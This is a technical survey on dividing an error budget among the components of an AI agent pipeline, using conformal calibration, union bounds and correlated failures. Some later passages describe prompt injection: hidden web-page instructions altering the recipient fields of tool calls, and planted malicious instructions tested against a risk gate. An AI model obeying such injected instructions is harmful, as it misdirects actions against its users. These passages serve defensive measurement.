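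No calculation can turn the planner's average confidence of 0.97 into a bound, because that average includes no data on outcomes. Suppose the technicians find that 14 of the 480 orders written from the right passage are wrong because of the planner. The integrator divides 14 by 500 rather than 480, because errors are measured as a share of all requests.

The tool wrapper's 99.9% success rate is per call, so if each request needs three calls, failures could affect about 0.3% of requests. The rate also counts a call as successful when it returns the wrong part number. The technicians therefore compare the returned data with the plant's records and find that wrong data spoiled two of the 500 orders.

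The verifier needs different treatment because it removes errors instead of adding them. Suppose its team planted 200 errors and the verifier missed 20.

| Component | Count | Estimate | 95% bound | 98.75% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | 20 of 500 requests | 4.0% | 5.76% | 6.44% |
| Planner | 14 of 500 requests | 2.8% | 4.34% | 4.94% |
| Tool wrapper | 2 of 500 requests | 0.4% | 1.25% | 1.61% |
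| Verifier | 20 of 200 planted errors | 10% | 14.2% | 15.8% |

With the 95% bounds, at most 11.4% of orders are wrong before verification and the verifier misses at most 14.2% of those, so at most 1.6% of orders are wrong after verification. The naive calculation at the start gave 0.71%. Both figures are within the 2% budget. However, each of the four bounds has up to a 5% chance of being too low. By the union bound, the chance that at least one is too low can be as high as 20%, so the 1.6% figure is guaranteed at only 80% confidence.

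The integrator therefore also has to divide the allowed chance of error among the bounds. To be 95% sure that all four bounds hold at once, the integrator can allow each a 1.25% chance of being wrong by using 98.75% bounds. The result is then 13.0% × 15.8% = 2.05%, just over the limit. The integrator could also divide the 5% unevenly and give more to components that are expensive to test.

Grading the finished orders directly gives a tighter upper bound on the system's error rate, because it doesn't add up four separate allowances for bad luck or assume that the verifier catches real mistakes as often as planted ones. If three of the 500 requests end in a wrong order that the verifier accepted, the 95% upper bound for the whole system is 1.5%, and with four it is 1.8%. However, the direct count doesn't show which team should improve its component, and the integrator has to repeat it after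 any change that could affect the errors. The integrator should use the direct count to decide whether the system meets its budget and the component bounds to divide that budget.

### The cost of a small allocation

If a component passes all *n* tests, its 95% upper bound is

$$u = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

This approximation is called the rule of three. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact formula for small medical trials in which no patient has an adverse reaction. In such a trial with 20 patients, the true rate of adverse reactions could still be almost 14%.

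Showing with 95% confidence that a component meets an allocation of 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, or about 4,700 tests if one fails. At 98.75% confidence, it takes about 4,400 tests without a failure. A component whose true error rate is exactly 0.1% will probably not pass, because it has only a 5% chance of handling 3,000 requests without an error. A component with a true rate of 0.01% has a 74% chance.

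Whether this much testing is practical depends on who checks the results. A program can compare 3,000 tool results with a database overnight, but a technician who needs five minutes to grade each work order would take 250 hours to grade 3,000. The integrator could instead allow the component a failure rate of 0.6%, which requires only 500 tests without a failure.

### When the mix of requests or the prior knowledge is uncertain

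All these bounds apply only to the operational profile that produced the test requests. In the earlier example, the retriever's error rate rose from 4% to 6% when the share of unusual questions doubled from a fifth to two-fifths. Suppose its 500 tests included 100 unusual questions, which accounted for 12 of the 20 misses. If we calculate an upper bound for each kind of question and combine the two using the new shares, the overall bound rises to about 10%, because unusual questions now carry more weight and only 100 tests covered them.

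*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) shows how much accuracy can depend on the profile, the mix of requests a model receives. GPT-4o answered 91% of questions correctly on one reading test and 55% on another. It would be right about 87% of the time if nine-tenths of requests resembled the first test, but only about 59% of the time if nine-tenths resembled the second. The same change would lower the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 90% and 84%, by only about five percentage points.

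The HIP-LLM method also allows for disagreement about what to believe before testing. A Bayesian estimate combines test results with a prior, which describes those earlier beliefs. Assessors don't have to agree on one prior, because HIP-LLM repeats the calculation for a range of priors and reports the lowest and highest results.

As a simplified example for the retriever, suppose one engineer expects a 2% miss rate, another expects 8%, and both give their belief the weight of 100 tests. After 20 misses in 500 tests, their mean estimates are (2 + 20)/600 = 3.7% and (8 + 20)/600 = 4.7%. After two misses in 50 tests, they would be 2.7% and 6.7%. The width of the range shows how much the estimate depends on the engineers' prior beliefs. For an upper bound on the miss rate, the integrator would need the highest upper limit that any of the priors gives, not the top of this range, because each estimate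 has its own sampling error.

HIP-LLM also shares information between related kinds of task, so results on routine questions could make the estimates for unusual ones more stable. This helps only if the two kinds are actually related.

The paper's numbers need checking before use. In its introductory example of three heads in ten coin flips, the stated priors give average estimates from 0.29 to 0.43, but the paper prints 0.31 to 0.38. It also gives GPT-4o an expected reliability of at least 0.80, but with the 55% score the weighted average would be about 0.68. These errors don't affect the idea of reporting a range.

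More fundamentally, HIP-LLM assumes each task starts in a fresh session, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues exclude agents whose tasks depend on one another. The method also averages over kinds of task, but every request to the maintenance assistant passes through all the components. An integrator could use HIP-LLM for the retriever or the planner alone, but not to combine them.

### Calibrated steps don't make a calibrated system

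An integrator can't avoid this counting by calibrating every component's confidence and multiplying the results. Lin and colleagues show why with a coin toss.

Suppose a system succeeds only when both of its steps succeed, and a single toss of a fair coin decides both. Each step succeeds half the time and always reports a confidence of one half, so both are perfectly calibrated. Multiplying the two confidences gives one quarter. But the system succeeds half the time if both steps succeed on heads, and never if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails. The reported confidences are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only those numbers can be right for both.

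What's missing is the correlation between the steps. If they succeed with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their correlation is $\rho$, then

$$P(\text{both succeed}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

With $p_1 = p_2 = 0.5$, this gives 0.5 for $\rho = 1$ and 0 for $\rho = -1$.

The problem is much smaller for a few reliable components. If two components have failure rates of 4% and 3%, the chance that at least one fails is between 4% and 7% by the earlier arithmetic, whatever the correlation. The range becomes too wide to be useful when there are many steps. If fifty steps each succeed 99% of the time, all fifty could succeed on anywhere from 50% to 99% of runs.

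The result also depends on what counts as a successful step. In the example where the system never succeeds, the first step reaches its own goal but guarantees that the second step fails. If a step counted as successful only when the whole task could still succeed, that first step would always fail, and its stated confidence of one half would be wrong. This definition removes the problem, but nobody can observe whether a step meets it while the system is running. Lin and colleagues therefore treat the choice of label as a trade-off. For a retriever, "found the right passage" is easy to check, but "left the planner able to succeed" is closer to what the integrator needs.

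They also measured the effect in ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent has up to 50 steps to complete a task. The simulator can calculate the remaining distance to the goal, so they counted a step as correct if it didn't increase that distance. In 512 runs with Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, they multiplied the success rates of the steps and predicted that 49.0% of runs would have no wrong step in the first 20, but 62.2% had none. For all 50 steps, the prediction was 13.9% and the actual figure was 27.4%. The predictions were too low because mistakes clustered in the same runs, as they did in the agent runs that Rahman and colleagues examined.

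Multiplying the agent's stated confidences can fail in the other direction. Lin and colleagues had a model answer chains of four unrelated questions. Calibration error was 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers, but 0.36 to 0.53 for the product of the confidences over a chain. In the one condition with a measurable correlation between errors, overconfidence contributed about ten times as much to the discrepancy as the correlation. For short chains like these, correcting each component's confidence may therefore matter more than modelling the dependence between errors.

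At every step, the agents in ALFWorld also estimated the chance that the whole task would succeed. Qwen's estimates were on average 12 percentage points too low in the first ten steps and 42 points too high in the last ten. Llama-3.1-8B was too confident throughout, by 30 points early on and 83 points at the end. A planner team that reports one average over all the steps of a looping component could hide a change like Qwen's, because the early underconfidence cancels some of the late overconfidence.

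The number of steps taken predicted success better than either model's own estimate. The comparison used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is guessing. The step count scored 0.76 for Qwen's runs and 0.77 for Llama's, while the models' own estimates scored 0.53 and 0.29. Llama was on average more confident in runs that failed. Recalibrating its estimates brought the calibration error almost to zero, but only by giving nearly every case the same number.

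These are small models. A stronger one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 72% of 300 questions that took at most six steps, compared with 66% for the older Qwen2.5-32B. Its calibration error was higher, at 0.25 against 0.13, but its stated confidence was better than the step count at ranking successes above failures. Since the better of these two signals changed between experiments, an integrator can't assume that a planner's confidence is informative without testing it on the system's own requests.

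### Combining confidence with a Bayesian network

A Bayesian network combines confidences more flexibly than multiplication. Each component is a node, arrows show which nodes affect others, and a table at each node gives its chance of success for every combination of results at the nodes that directly affect it. In principle, the tables can include the dependence between components that multiplication leaves out.

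In *Bayesian Uncertainty Propagation for Agentic RAG Pipelines*, Donaldson, Walker and colleagues (2026) built such a network for a question-answering system with a planner, an evaluator that judges the retrieved evidence, and a generator that writes the answer. For the planner and the evaluator, they measured how much the output varied when they reran the stage. For the generator, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability it gave to "yes". The last node combined the three signals under the rule that the whole system fails if any stage fails.

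They tested it on 200 questions from each of two benchmarks, using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4.1-Nano. The ranges below cover both models.

| Calibration error | HotpotQA | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.34–0.37 | 0.15–0.22 |
| Evaluator | 0.42–0.47 | 0.12–0.21 |
| Generator | 0.25–0.27 | 0.37–0.42 |
| Combined | 0.11–0.14 | 0.48–0.49 |

Combining the signals gave a better result than any single stage on HotpotQA but a worse one on StrategyQA. Much of the difference comes from the strict rule, which counts the system as failing if any stage fails. If three stages each have an independent 30% chance of failure, the rule gives the system a 66% chance, even if many of those failures would do no harm. Donaldson and colleagues report that these high estimates fitted HotpotQA, where the models were often wrong, but greatly overstated the risk on StrategyQA, where the models were right more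 often. The good result on HotpotQA may therefore owe more to the difficulty of the questions than to the network.

The signals were also weak. On StrategyQA, the planner's and evaluator's scores separated right answers from wrong ones no better than guessing, but the rule gave them as much influence as the generator's. Donaldson and colleagues suggest a softer rule that learns how often a failure at each stage makes the final answer wrong. The maintenance assistant would need this too, because in the earlier example its planner still wrote a correct order after 40% of the retriever's misses. Both models are old and small by current standards, so the error values may not carry over to newer ones, but a rule that counts harmless failures would still overstate the risk with a better model.

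Custers and Aslansefat used a similar rule for four agents that prepare insurance data, build a risk model, review it and explain it. In one example, most stages had a certainty of around 80%, and the network's estimate for the whole workflow was 55%. They then compared three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on the original data and on 20 deliberately altered datasets.

| | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2.5 |
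|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow score, original data | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Workflow score, altered data | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Altered datasets in which the agents detected the error | 45% | 65% | 90% |

The paper labels these scores "uncertainty", but a higher score means a more confident workflow. The most confident model detected the fewest errors, and altering the data hardly changed any model's score. The score changed much more with temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. It was 87% when every agent had a low temperature and 43% when one agent had a high temperature and the others had moderate ones. This suggests that the score mostly reflects how predictable the wording is. If an integrator gave components with low scores a larger share of the error budget, components would get more of the budget for varying their wording, and a confident planner working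 from an outdated manual would look like the safest part of the system.

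## Can an end-to-end error limit be split with a statistical guarantee?

Conformal methods can split an error limit among components and guarantee that the total error stays within it, even when the components' confidence scores are as unreliable as those in the last section. But the guarantee holds only on average, and only for the system that the integrator calibrated.

### Why conformal calibration works

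Conformal prediction keeps every answer that scores at or below a threshold. To set the threshold from *n* held-out questions with a permitted error α, the method ranks the correct answers' scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. In the earlier example, with 99 questions and a 10% limit, that was position 90.

This works because adding the score of the new question's correct answer to the list makes 100 scores, and if the new question comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to be in any of the 100 positions. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the method keeps the correct answer. The only assumption is exchangeability, which means that the new question could have swapped places with any of the old ones.

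The 90% is an average over all the sets of 99 questions that the integrator might have drawn. For about 46% of those sets, the true error rate is above 10%. A stricter variant, called "probably approximately correct", limits the chance of drawing such a set but has to keep more answers.

Conformal risk control applies the same reasoning to any loss between 0 and 1 that can only rise as the threshold loosens, such as the share of requests that end in an accepted wrong work order. The integrator picks the loosest threshold at which

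$$\frac{\text{errors on the held-out requests} + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha.$$

Adding 1 counts the next request as an error. The left side can't fall below 1/(*n* + 1), so a 2% limit needs at least 49 held-out requests, and an allocation of 0.1% needs at least 999. The rule of three needs about three times as many because its limit holds with 95% confidence instead of on average.

### Adding a retriever's errors to a language model's

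TRAQ (Li et al., 2023) was an early attempt to give retrieval-augmented generation an end-to-end guarantee. It sets one threshold for the retriever and another for the language model.

The retriever scores a passage by the similarity between its vector and the question's. Calibration sets a threshold on this score so that the set of retrieved passages omits the right one with a probability of at most α<sub>R</sub>. For the language model, TRAQ samples 30 answers for each question-passage pair, groups answers with the same meaning, and uses the size of a group as the model's confidence in it. It calibrates a second threshold, on this confidence, with the right passage in the prompt, so that the resulting set of answers omits the correct one with a probability of at most α<sub>L</sub>. For a new question, TRAQ builds a set of answers for each passage it has kept and merges the sets.

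The merged set can omit the correct answer only if the retriever dropped the right passage, or if the language model had that passage and still dropped the correct answer. By the union bound,

$$P(\text{correct answer missing}) \le \alpha_R + \alpha_L = \alpha.$$

Any split of α satisfies this, but some splits produce shorter lists of answers than others. TRAQ searches for one that does, using Bayesian optimisation. It tries a split, measures the average number of distinct answers, updates a statistical model of how that number depends on the split, and uses the model to choose the next split. Afterwards it recalibrates both thresholds on different questions, because the chosen split may have performed well partly by chance. Li and colleagues used 1,000 questions from each of four collections: 300 for this search, 300 for calibration and 400 for testing.

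The search made the sets 16.2% smaller on average at the two highest coverage levels, 80% and 90%, but made little difference at lower levels. With GPT-3.5 and 90% coverage, the sets still held 5.9 to 12.6 distinct answers on average, depending on the collection, and 7.2 to 21.3 under the stricter kind of guarantee. A technician who received ten candidate work orders would still have to choose one, and a 2% error limit would probably make the list longer.

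Li and colleagues also left the hardest cases out of their experiments, keeping only questions for which the right passage was among the top 20 results and a correct answer was among the 30 samples. If the language model never produces the correct answer, no threshold can put it in the set. They also defined correctness leniently, accepting any answer with a word-overlap score above 0.3 against the reference answer, so a work order with one wrong torque setting would easily pass.

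Wang, Fan and Wang (2025), in *SAFER*, drop the assumption that the model always produces a correct answer. They first find how many samples keep the chance of having no correct answer below α, and the method abstains if even the maximum number isn't enough. Then they calibrate a filter with its own limit β, using only questions for which the samples included a correct answer. The filter can cause an error only where the sampling succeeded, so the total is at most

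$$\alpha + (1-\alpha)\beta = \alpha + \beta - \alpha\beta.$$

Two limits of 5% give a total of 9.75% instead of 10%. For two limits of 1%, the difference is a hundredth of a percentage point, so for an integrator with a 2% budget, the ability to abstain matters much more than the tighter formula. Both steps also use the same language model, so the limit isn't yet divided between teams.

### Exact sums in a cascade

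CompCRC, a method from Sun and colleagues, splits the budget of a cascade, their chain of models that each answer a query or pass it on. It doesn't need the union bound, because the risk contributions in such a chain add up exactly. If *Z<sub>k</sub>* is 1 when a query reaches model *k* and the model accepts its own wrong answer, and 0 otherwise, then

$$P(\text{accepted wrong answer}) = E[Z_1] + E[Z_2] + \dots + E[Z_K].$$

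Each stage's allocation is proportional to a weight:

$$\alpha_k = \alpha\,\frac{w_k}{w_1 + \dots + w_K}, \qquad w_k = u_k^{a}\; p_k^{-b/2}\; (1+e_k)^{c}.$$

*u<sub>k</sub>* is higher for cheaper models, *p<sub>k</sub>* is the share of queries that reach the stage, and *e<sub>k</sub>* is the stage's error rate among the answers it accepts. The exponents *a*, *b* and *c* are each 0 or 1, which gives eight rules, including equal shares when all three are 0. A larger allocation lets a cheap model answer more queries itself. Stages with higher error rates also get larger allocations, as under the ARINC rule, but *e<sub>k</sub>* can't exceed 1, so a high error rate can at most double a stage's weight.

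CompCRC uses separate data for three jobs:

- On 255 queries, it works out allocations and acceptance thresholds for each rule and keeps the cheapest workable candidate.
- On another 1,000, it selects the candidate with the lowest cost per unit of accuracy.
- On a third group, it certifies the selected candidate. Each of the three stages has its own certification set, with 318, 318 and 384 queries.

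A candidate chosen because it did well on some queries will tend to do worse on new ones, so the certification queries must play no part in the choice. For each stage, CompCRC runs the whole cascade on all *n<sub>k</sub>* certification queries and counts the wrong answers *m<sub>k</sub>* that this stage accepted. The stage passes if

$$\frac{m_k + 1}{n_k + 1} \le \alpha_k.$$

The cascade goes live only if every stage passes. Otherwise, a fallback policy that the integrator fixed in advance takes over.

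The proof considers one stage at a time. Let *S* be the number of queries on which the stage accepts a wrong answer, out of its *n* certification queries and one future query. Each of these *n* + 1 queries is equally likely to be the future one, so the future query is an error with probability *S*/(*n* + 1). If it is, the certification set contains the other *S* − 1 errors, and the stage passes only if *S*/(*n* + 1) ≤ α<sub>k</sub>. The probability that the stage passes and then gets the future query wrong is therefore *S*/(*n* + 1) if that is at most α<sub>k</sub>, and zero otherwise. Requiring the other stages to pass can only lower this probability. Adding up the stages gives at most α, even if their errors are correlated.

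Passing the test doesn't show that a stage is within its allocation. Suppose a stage with a 2% allocation has a true risk contribution of 3% and is tested on 300 certification queries. It passes if it makes at most five errors, which happens about 11% of the time. Its average contribution over all certification attempts is only about 0.3%, because failed attempts count as zero. But an integrator whose cascade has passed still faces the full 3% from that stage. The 95% Clopper-Pearson bound for five errors in 300 queries is about 3.5%, so a test based on that bound would have rejected the stage.

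### Results with a 45% error budget

Sun and colleagues tested a cascade of three small models on exam questions (MMLU), school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and multiple-choice text completions (HellaSwag). Their main comparison uses an error budget of 45%. In trials of other budgets, the cascade passed at budgets as low as 35% for MMLU, 30% for GSM8K and 40% for HellaSwag. All of these would be too high for work orders.

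The middle model alone was cheaper than the certified cascade and more accurate on every dataset. The costs below are relative to a simpler routing method.

| Dataset | Cascade accuracy | Cascade cost | Middle model accuracy | Middle model cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 83.3% | 1.29 | 85.0% | 1.10 |
| GSM8K | 75.3% | 1.11 | 86.7% | 1.05 |
| HellaSwag | 65.0% | 1.11 | 69.3% | 1.07 |

The middle model was wrong on 13.3% of the GSM8K test questions, so it would probably have passed the 20% limit that the cascade failed. Stronger models would lower all the error rates, but an integrator would still need to check whether the cascade beats its best single model.

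*Conformal Cascade* (2026) instead has each model produce a conformal set and pass the query on if the set is too large. On the same 300 MMLU questions, Sun and colleagues found the cascade was right 85.0% of the time, the same as the middle model alone. It cost almost 18 times as much as CompCRC, partly because it sampled 16 answers at every stage.

The allocation rules differed mostly in how they traded accuracy against cost. Compared with equal shares, the rule based only on cost made the HellaSwag cascade a third cheaper and lowered its accuracy from 66.3% to 65.0%. It lowered accuracy by about three percentage points on each of the other two datasets.

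On the MMLU certification queries, the three stages' accepted errors add up to about 40% of queries, but on the test questions the same cascade accepted wrong answers only 16.7% of the time. That gap is far too large to be chance. The certification queries were probably harder, although the guarantee assumes they are exchangeable with future queries. Here the mismatch made the certification too strict, but if the easier questions had been in the certification sets, the cascade could have passed and then made far more errors on the harder ones than its budget allowed.

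The guarantee does not count errors in fallback answers, so a cascade that always failed certification would satisfy it however often its fallback was wrong. It also does not count errors on single queries that no stage accepts, for which the cascade returns the most confident answer it already has. This happened on only three of the 300 GSM8K test questions, but the reported accuracy and risk imply that all three answers were wrong. In the maintenance assistant, rejected requests might go to a technician, whose mistakes would still produce wrong work orders, so the integrator would have to give the technician a share of the error budget too.

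GSM8K also provides the clearest example of what a rigid split costs. With a limit of 25%, the estimated total risk was 18.2%, but certification failed:

| Stage | Allocation | Certification statistic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 14.62% | 9.72% | Pass |
| Second model | 7.31% | 5.33% | Pass |
| Third model | 3.07% | 3.12% | Fail |
| Total | 25% | 18.2% | Fail |

The third model failed because it accepted 11 wrong answers in 384 queries, and it would have passed with 10. The first model had nearly five percentage points of unused error allowance, about a hundred times the third model's shortfall. Iterative risk allocation, which robot planners use to reclaim unused risk, would have reallocated some of that allowance. But an integrator who changes allocations after seeing the certification results loses the guarantee and needs fresh certification data to restore it.

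### Certifying only the whole system

An integrator can avoid this kind of failure by testing only the total. A cascade that passes every stage's test always passes a single test of the total on the same queries, because each stage's statistic includes its own added 1. The GSM8K cascade would almost certainly have passed a 25% limit on its total.

Even so, CompCRC did slightly better than Global-CRC, the whole-system method that Sun and colleagues compared it with. On MMLU, CompCRC passed with a 35% budget, while Global-CRC passed only at 45%. With the 45% budget, CompCRC was also more accurate on all three datasets, by 0.7 to 2 percentage points, or two to six questions out of 300. But the two methods choose their acceptance thresholds differently, so they certified different cascades, and we can't tell from this comparison whether certifying each stage helped.

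A calculation for the maintenance assistant separates the two effects. The assistant isn't a cascade, because every request passes through all its components, but the risk contributions still add exactly if technicians attribute each wrong order to one component. Suppose that the retriever, planner and tool wrapper each cause wrong orders on 0.4% of requests, after verification, for a total of 1.2%. The integrator divides the 2% budget equally and tries to certify each component on its own 1,000 graded requests. Each component passes about 79% of the time, so all three pass only 48% of the time. A single test of the total on 1,000 requests would pass the same system about 98% of the time, with a third as many graded requests.

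The integrator can find out which component caused a failure by recording the source of each error in the whole-system test. This gives much the same information as certifying each component, without requiring every component to pass.

*PASC* (Kotte, 2026) calibrates the whole chain without splitting the error limit. It records the worst component score for each held-out request, then sets one threshold from all of these worst scores. All the components are within the threshold exactly when the worst one is, so the method doesn't need the union bound. However, the scores must be on a common scale. If 0.7 is a typical score for the retriever and a terrible one for the planner, the shared threshold will mostly reflect the retriever's scores.

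Kotte's evidence is weak. The experiments scored the models' predicted labels instead of the true labels that conformal prediction would use, so the reported coverage of 96.4% measures how often the models were confident. At a target of 80%, coverage was only 76.6%. The calibration and test samples also seem to have differed. At a target of 90%, coverage for the first component was 86.0%, but it averaged 90.2% when Kotte mixed the two samples and split them again at random.

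The best argument against a single total is that it can hide rare but serious failures. In *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) study agents whose tool calls contain several fields, such as the recipient and text of an email. Hidden instructions in a web page might reasonably influence the text but should never change the recipient. Fields like the recipient, which set the target of an action, made up about 12% of all fields. If all the violations fell on these target fields, an average limit of 1% over all fields would allow violations in about 8% of them (1%/0.12).

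They therefore give each kind of field its own limit and threshold. In tests at a 1% limit, violations in the target fields stayed at or below 0.3%. But fields for passwords and other credentials were so rare that each split of the data had at most 22 for calibration. The smallest limit the method could certify for these fields averaged between 6.7% and 63.6%, depending on the model, so they had to be pooled with other high-risk fields. An integrator has the same difficulty with rare but dangerous work orders. For example, a separate whole-system limit for torque errors makes sense only if the integrator can collect enough requests that involve torque.

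### Planners and tools

An agent's planner decides at run time which tools to call and how often, so there may be no fixed list of stages to divide a budget among. One response is to calibrate each kind of operation. In *Proof-of-Perception* (Fayyazi and Akrami, 2026), a model writes a small program of tool calls to answer questions about documents and charts. Each operation, such as reading text or locating an object, returns a conformal set with a 90% coverage target. Coverage was between 90.2% and 91.3% for the four kinds of operation, but the sets for the final answers contained the correct answer only 88.6% of the time.

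Fayyazi and Akrami acknowledge that the guarantees for single operations don't carry over to the answer. If four operations each have 90% coverage, the union bound guarantees only 60% coverage for all four together. The sets were still useful for deciding where to use more computation. On one dataset of questions about text in images, calibrating every operation instead of only the final answer reduced the share of answers without supporting evidence from 11.9% to 9.3%.

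The alternative is to calibrate on complete runs. *CoFineLLM* (2025), a method for robots that follow written instructions, scores each calibration mission by the planner's worst error over all its steps, so the guarantee covers the whole plan. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) calibrates a gate that stops an agent before a risky action, and counts any harm up to that point against the run.

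They also show that a limit per step can be misleading. If 20% of ten-step runs contain one harmful step, only 2% of the steps are harmful. In tests with planted malicious instructions, a gate calibrated on the rate per step stayed within its limit, but in three of the four settings reported, harm occurred in as many runs as with no gate, between 13% and 23%. Gates calibrated on complete runs kept the average harm within budget, but at strict budgets they stopped almost every run and handed it to a human.

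All these methods calibrate on a fixed batch of examples. *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (2025) instead keeps adjusting a single threshold while it trains the agent, but its guarantee holds only in the long run, so it is little help to an integrator who has to approve a particular version.

### Choosing models under one quality limit

The method in *SCOPE* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also sets no limits for individual components. It picks a language model for each component to minimize the cost of the whole system while keeping its average quality above a threshold. In the experiments, the threshold was 99% of the quality reached when every component used GPT-5.2, the most expensive candidate.

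Some earlier methods assume that the components' effects are independent, or that a better model in one component always improves the system. SCOPE assumes neither, so it can handle cases like the stronger retriever that made the planner worse. It works as follows:

1. Try many combinations on a few queries each, mostly built from one cheap model, and evaluate the better ones on more queries.
2. Calculate a range of plausible costs and qualities for every combination, on the assumption that combinations with most of their models in common perform similarly.
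3. Pick the combination with the lowest plausible cost among those that could still meet the quality threshold.
4. Run it on one query at a time, starting with the queries whose results are most uncertain, and drop it as soon as it looks too poor or too expensive.
5. Repeat until the search budget runs out, and return the cheapest combination that has met the threshold.

Testing query by query saves a lot of money. In one task, SCOPE ruled out 79% of the combinations it tried after at most 40 of the 156 queries. The three systems each had three to five components, with 23 candidate models for each component, giving up to 6.4 million combinations. On new queries, the chosen combinations cost 2% to 5% as much as using GPT-5.2 for every component.

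| Task | Accuracy with GPT-5.2 throughout | Accuracy with SCOPE's choice | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning questions into database queries | 34% | 41% | 3% |
| Converting data formats | 37% | 39% | 5% |
| Filling in missing data | 74% | 88% | 2% |

These results support testing combinations of models instead of using the best model for every component. But SCOPE didn't always find the most accurate combination. In the format task, random search found one that was right 51% of the time, though it cost about twice as much as SCOPE's.

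The guarantee is narrower than an error budget. It limits the chance that the returned combination misses the threshold on the queries used for the search, so it doesn't cover future requests. It also depends on the assumption about similar combinations, whose constants Huang and colleagues tuned instead of deriving. Because the threshold is relative to GPT-5.2, it limits absolute error only weakly: a system can come within 1% of the reference and still be wrong on two-thirds of requests. The researchers' slides list "dynamic and agentic systems" as future work for SCOPE.

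### What prevents separate teams from using these methods

CompCRC gives each stage its own allocation, but no team can certify its stage alone. The test must run the whole cascade because a stage's risk contribution depends on which queries the earlier stages pass on. Suppose the second model accepts half the queries that reach it and gets 10% of those wrong. If the first model passes on 20% of all queries, the second contributes 20% × 50% × 10% = 1% to the system's risk. If the first model's team makes it more cautious and it passes on 40%, the second model's contribution doubles to 2%, even if its error rate stays the same. The error rate would probably change too, since the extra queries are ones the first model used to answer.

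Any change upstream therefore invalidates the certificates of the stages after it. The integrator has to run every team's current version on newly graded requests. Recertifying after each update also weakens the guarantee unless the integrator plans for it, as a later section explains. Using SCOPE requires even more access, because the integrator must be able to swap the model inside every team's component.

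TRAQ comes closest to letting teams calibrate separately. It runs the language model on one passage at a time and calibrates it on the correct passage, regardless of what else the retriever returns. If the retriever team installs a new search model, only the retriever's threshold needs recalibrating, as long as the questions and passages come from the same source. This method takes a lot of computation, because TRAQ typically keeps about 15 passages and samples 30 answers for each, or about 450 answers per question. A planner that reads all the passages in a single prompt would need far less computation, but a new retriever could then change the planner's error rate, and the integrator would have to recalibrate both components.

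## What happens to the budget when components fail together?

Correlated errors don't invalidate the guarantees of TRAQ and CompCRC, but they can seriously harm a system that relies on one component to make up for another's failure. In the invented maintenance assistant, the verifier is supposed to catch the planner's mistakes, but the two could easily fail together. If they use the same base model, or models trained on much the same text, both may accept the same wrong torque setting. If their prompts share an ambiguous instruction, both may misread it. If the search index lacks the current manual, neither will have access to it. An outage at one cloud provider could stop all four components at once.

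### How far dependence can move the total

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent about to send an outside service text based on two messages. A classifier gives one message a 45% chance of containing company secrets and the other a 25% chance. If the second message contains secrets only when the first does, the chance that at least one contains secrets is 45%. If they never both contain secrets, it is 70%. If they are independent, it is 1 − 0.55 × 0.75 = 58.75%. A monitor that compared each message separately with a 50% limit would allow the text to be sent in all three cases.

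For any two events with probabilities *a* and *b*, the possible ranges are

$$\max(a,b) \le P(A \text{ or } B) \le \min(1,\,a+b),$$

$$\max(0,\,a+b-1) \le P(A \text{ and } B) \le \min(a,b).$$

A chain fails if either component fails, so its risk follows the first formula. A redundant pair fails only if both components fail, so its risk follows the second. The difference is large when failures are rare. For two components that each fail on 4% of requests, the system's failure rate could be:

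| | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 4% | 7.84% | 8% |
| Redundant pair | 0% | 0.16% | 4% |

Wrongly assuming independence makes little difference in the chain, but in the redundant pair the true rate could be 25 times the estimate.

The maintenance assistant is a chain up to the verifier. With the verifier included, it resembles a redundant pair, because a wrong order goes out only if an earlier component makes an error and the verifier misses it. If the components' rates are right, their sum of 7.1% is a safe upper bound on the error rate before verification. Multiplying that by the verifier's 10% miss rate doesn't give a safe bound on the wrong orders that go out, because whatever causes an error may also cause the verifier to miss it. If this happened with every error, all 7.1% would go out.

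### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

In the 1970s, software engineers proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification and the versions vote. Its promised reliability depended on the versions failing independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that independent failure is unlikely even if the teams never speak to each other, because some inputs are harder than others and most teams will struggle with the hard ones.

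Let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input $x$. The probability that two randomly chosen versions both fail is then

$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta).$$

If the versions failed independently, only the first term would remain. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so any variation in difficulty makes the versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

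The retriever from the earlier example fails on 2% of routine questions and 12% of unusual ones, or 4% overall when a fifth of the questions are unusual. Suppose another team builds a second retriever with the same rates, and the two fail independently within each kind of question. Both then fail on 0.8 × 0.02² + 0.2 × 0.12² = 0.32% of questions, twice the 0.16% expected if they failed independently across all questions. The rate doubles because both retrievers fail more often on unusual questions, even if they share no index, model or prompt.

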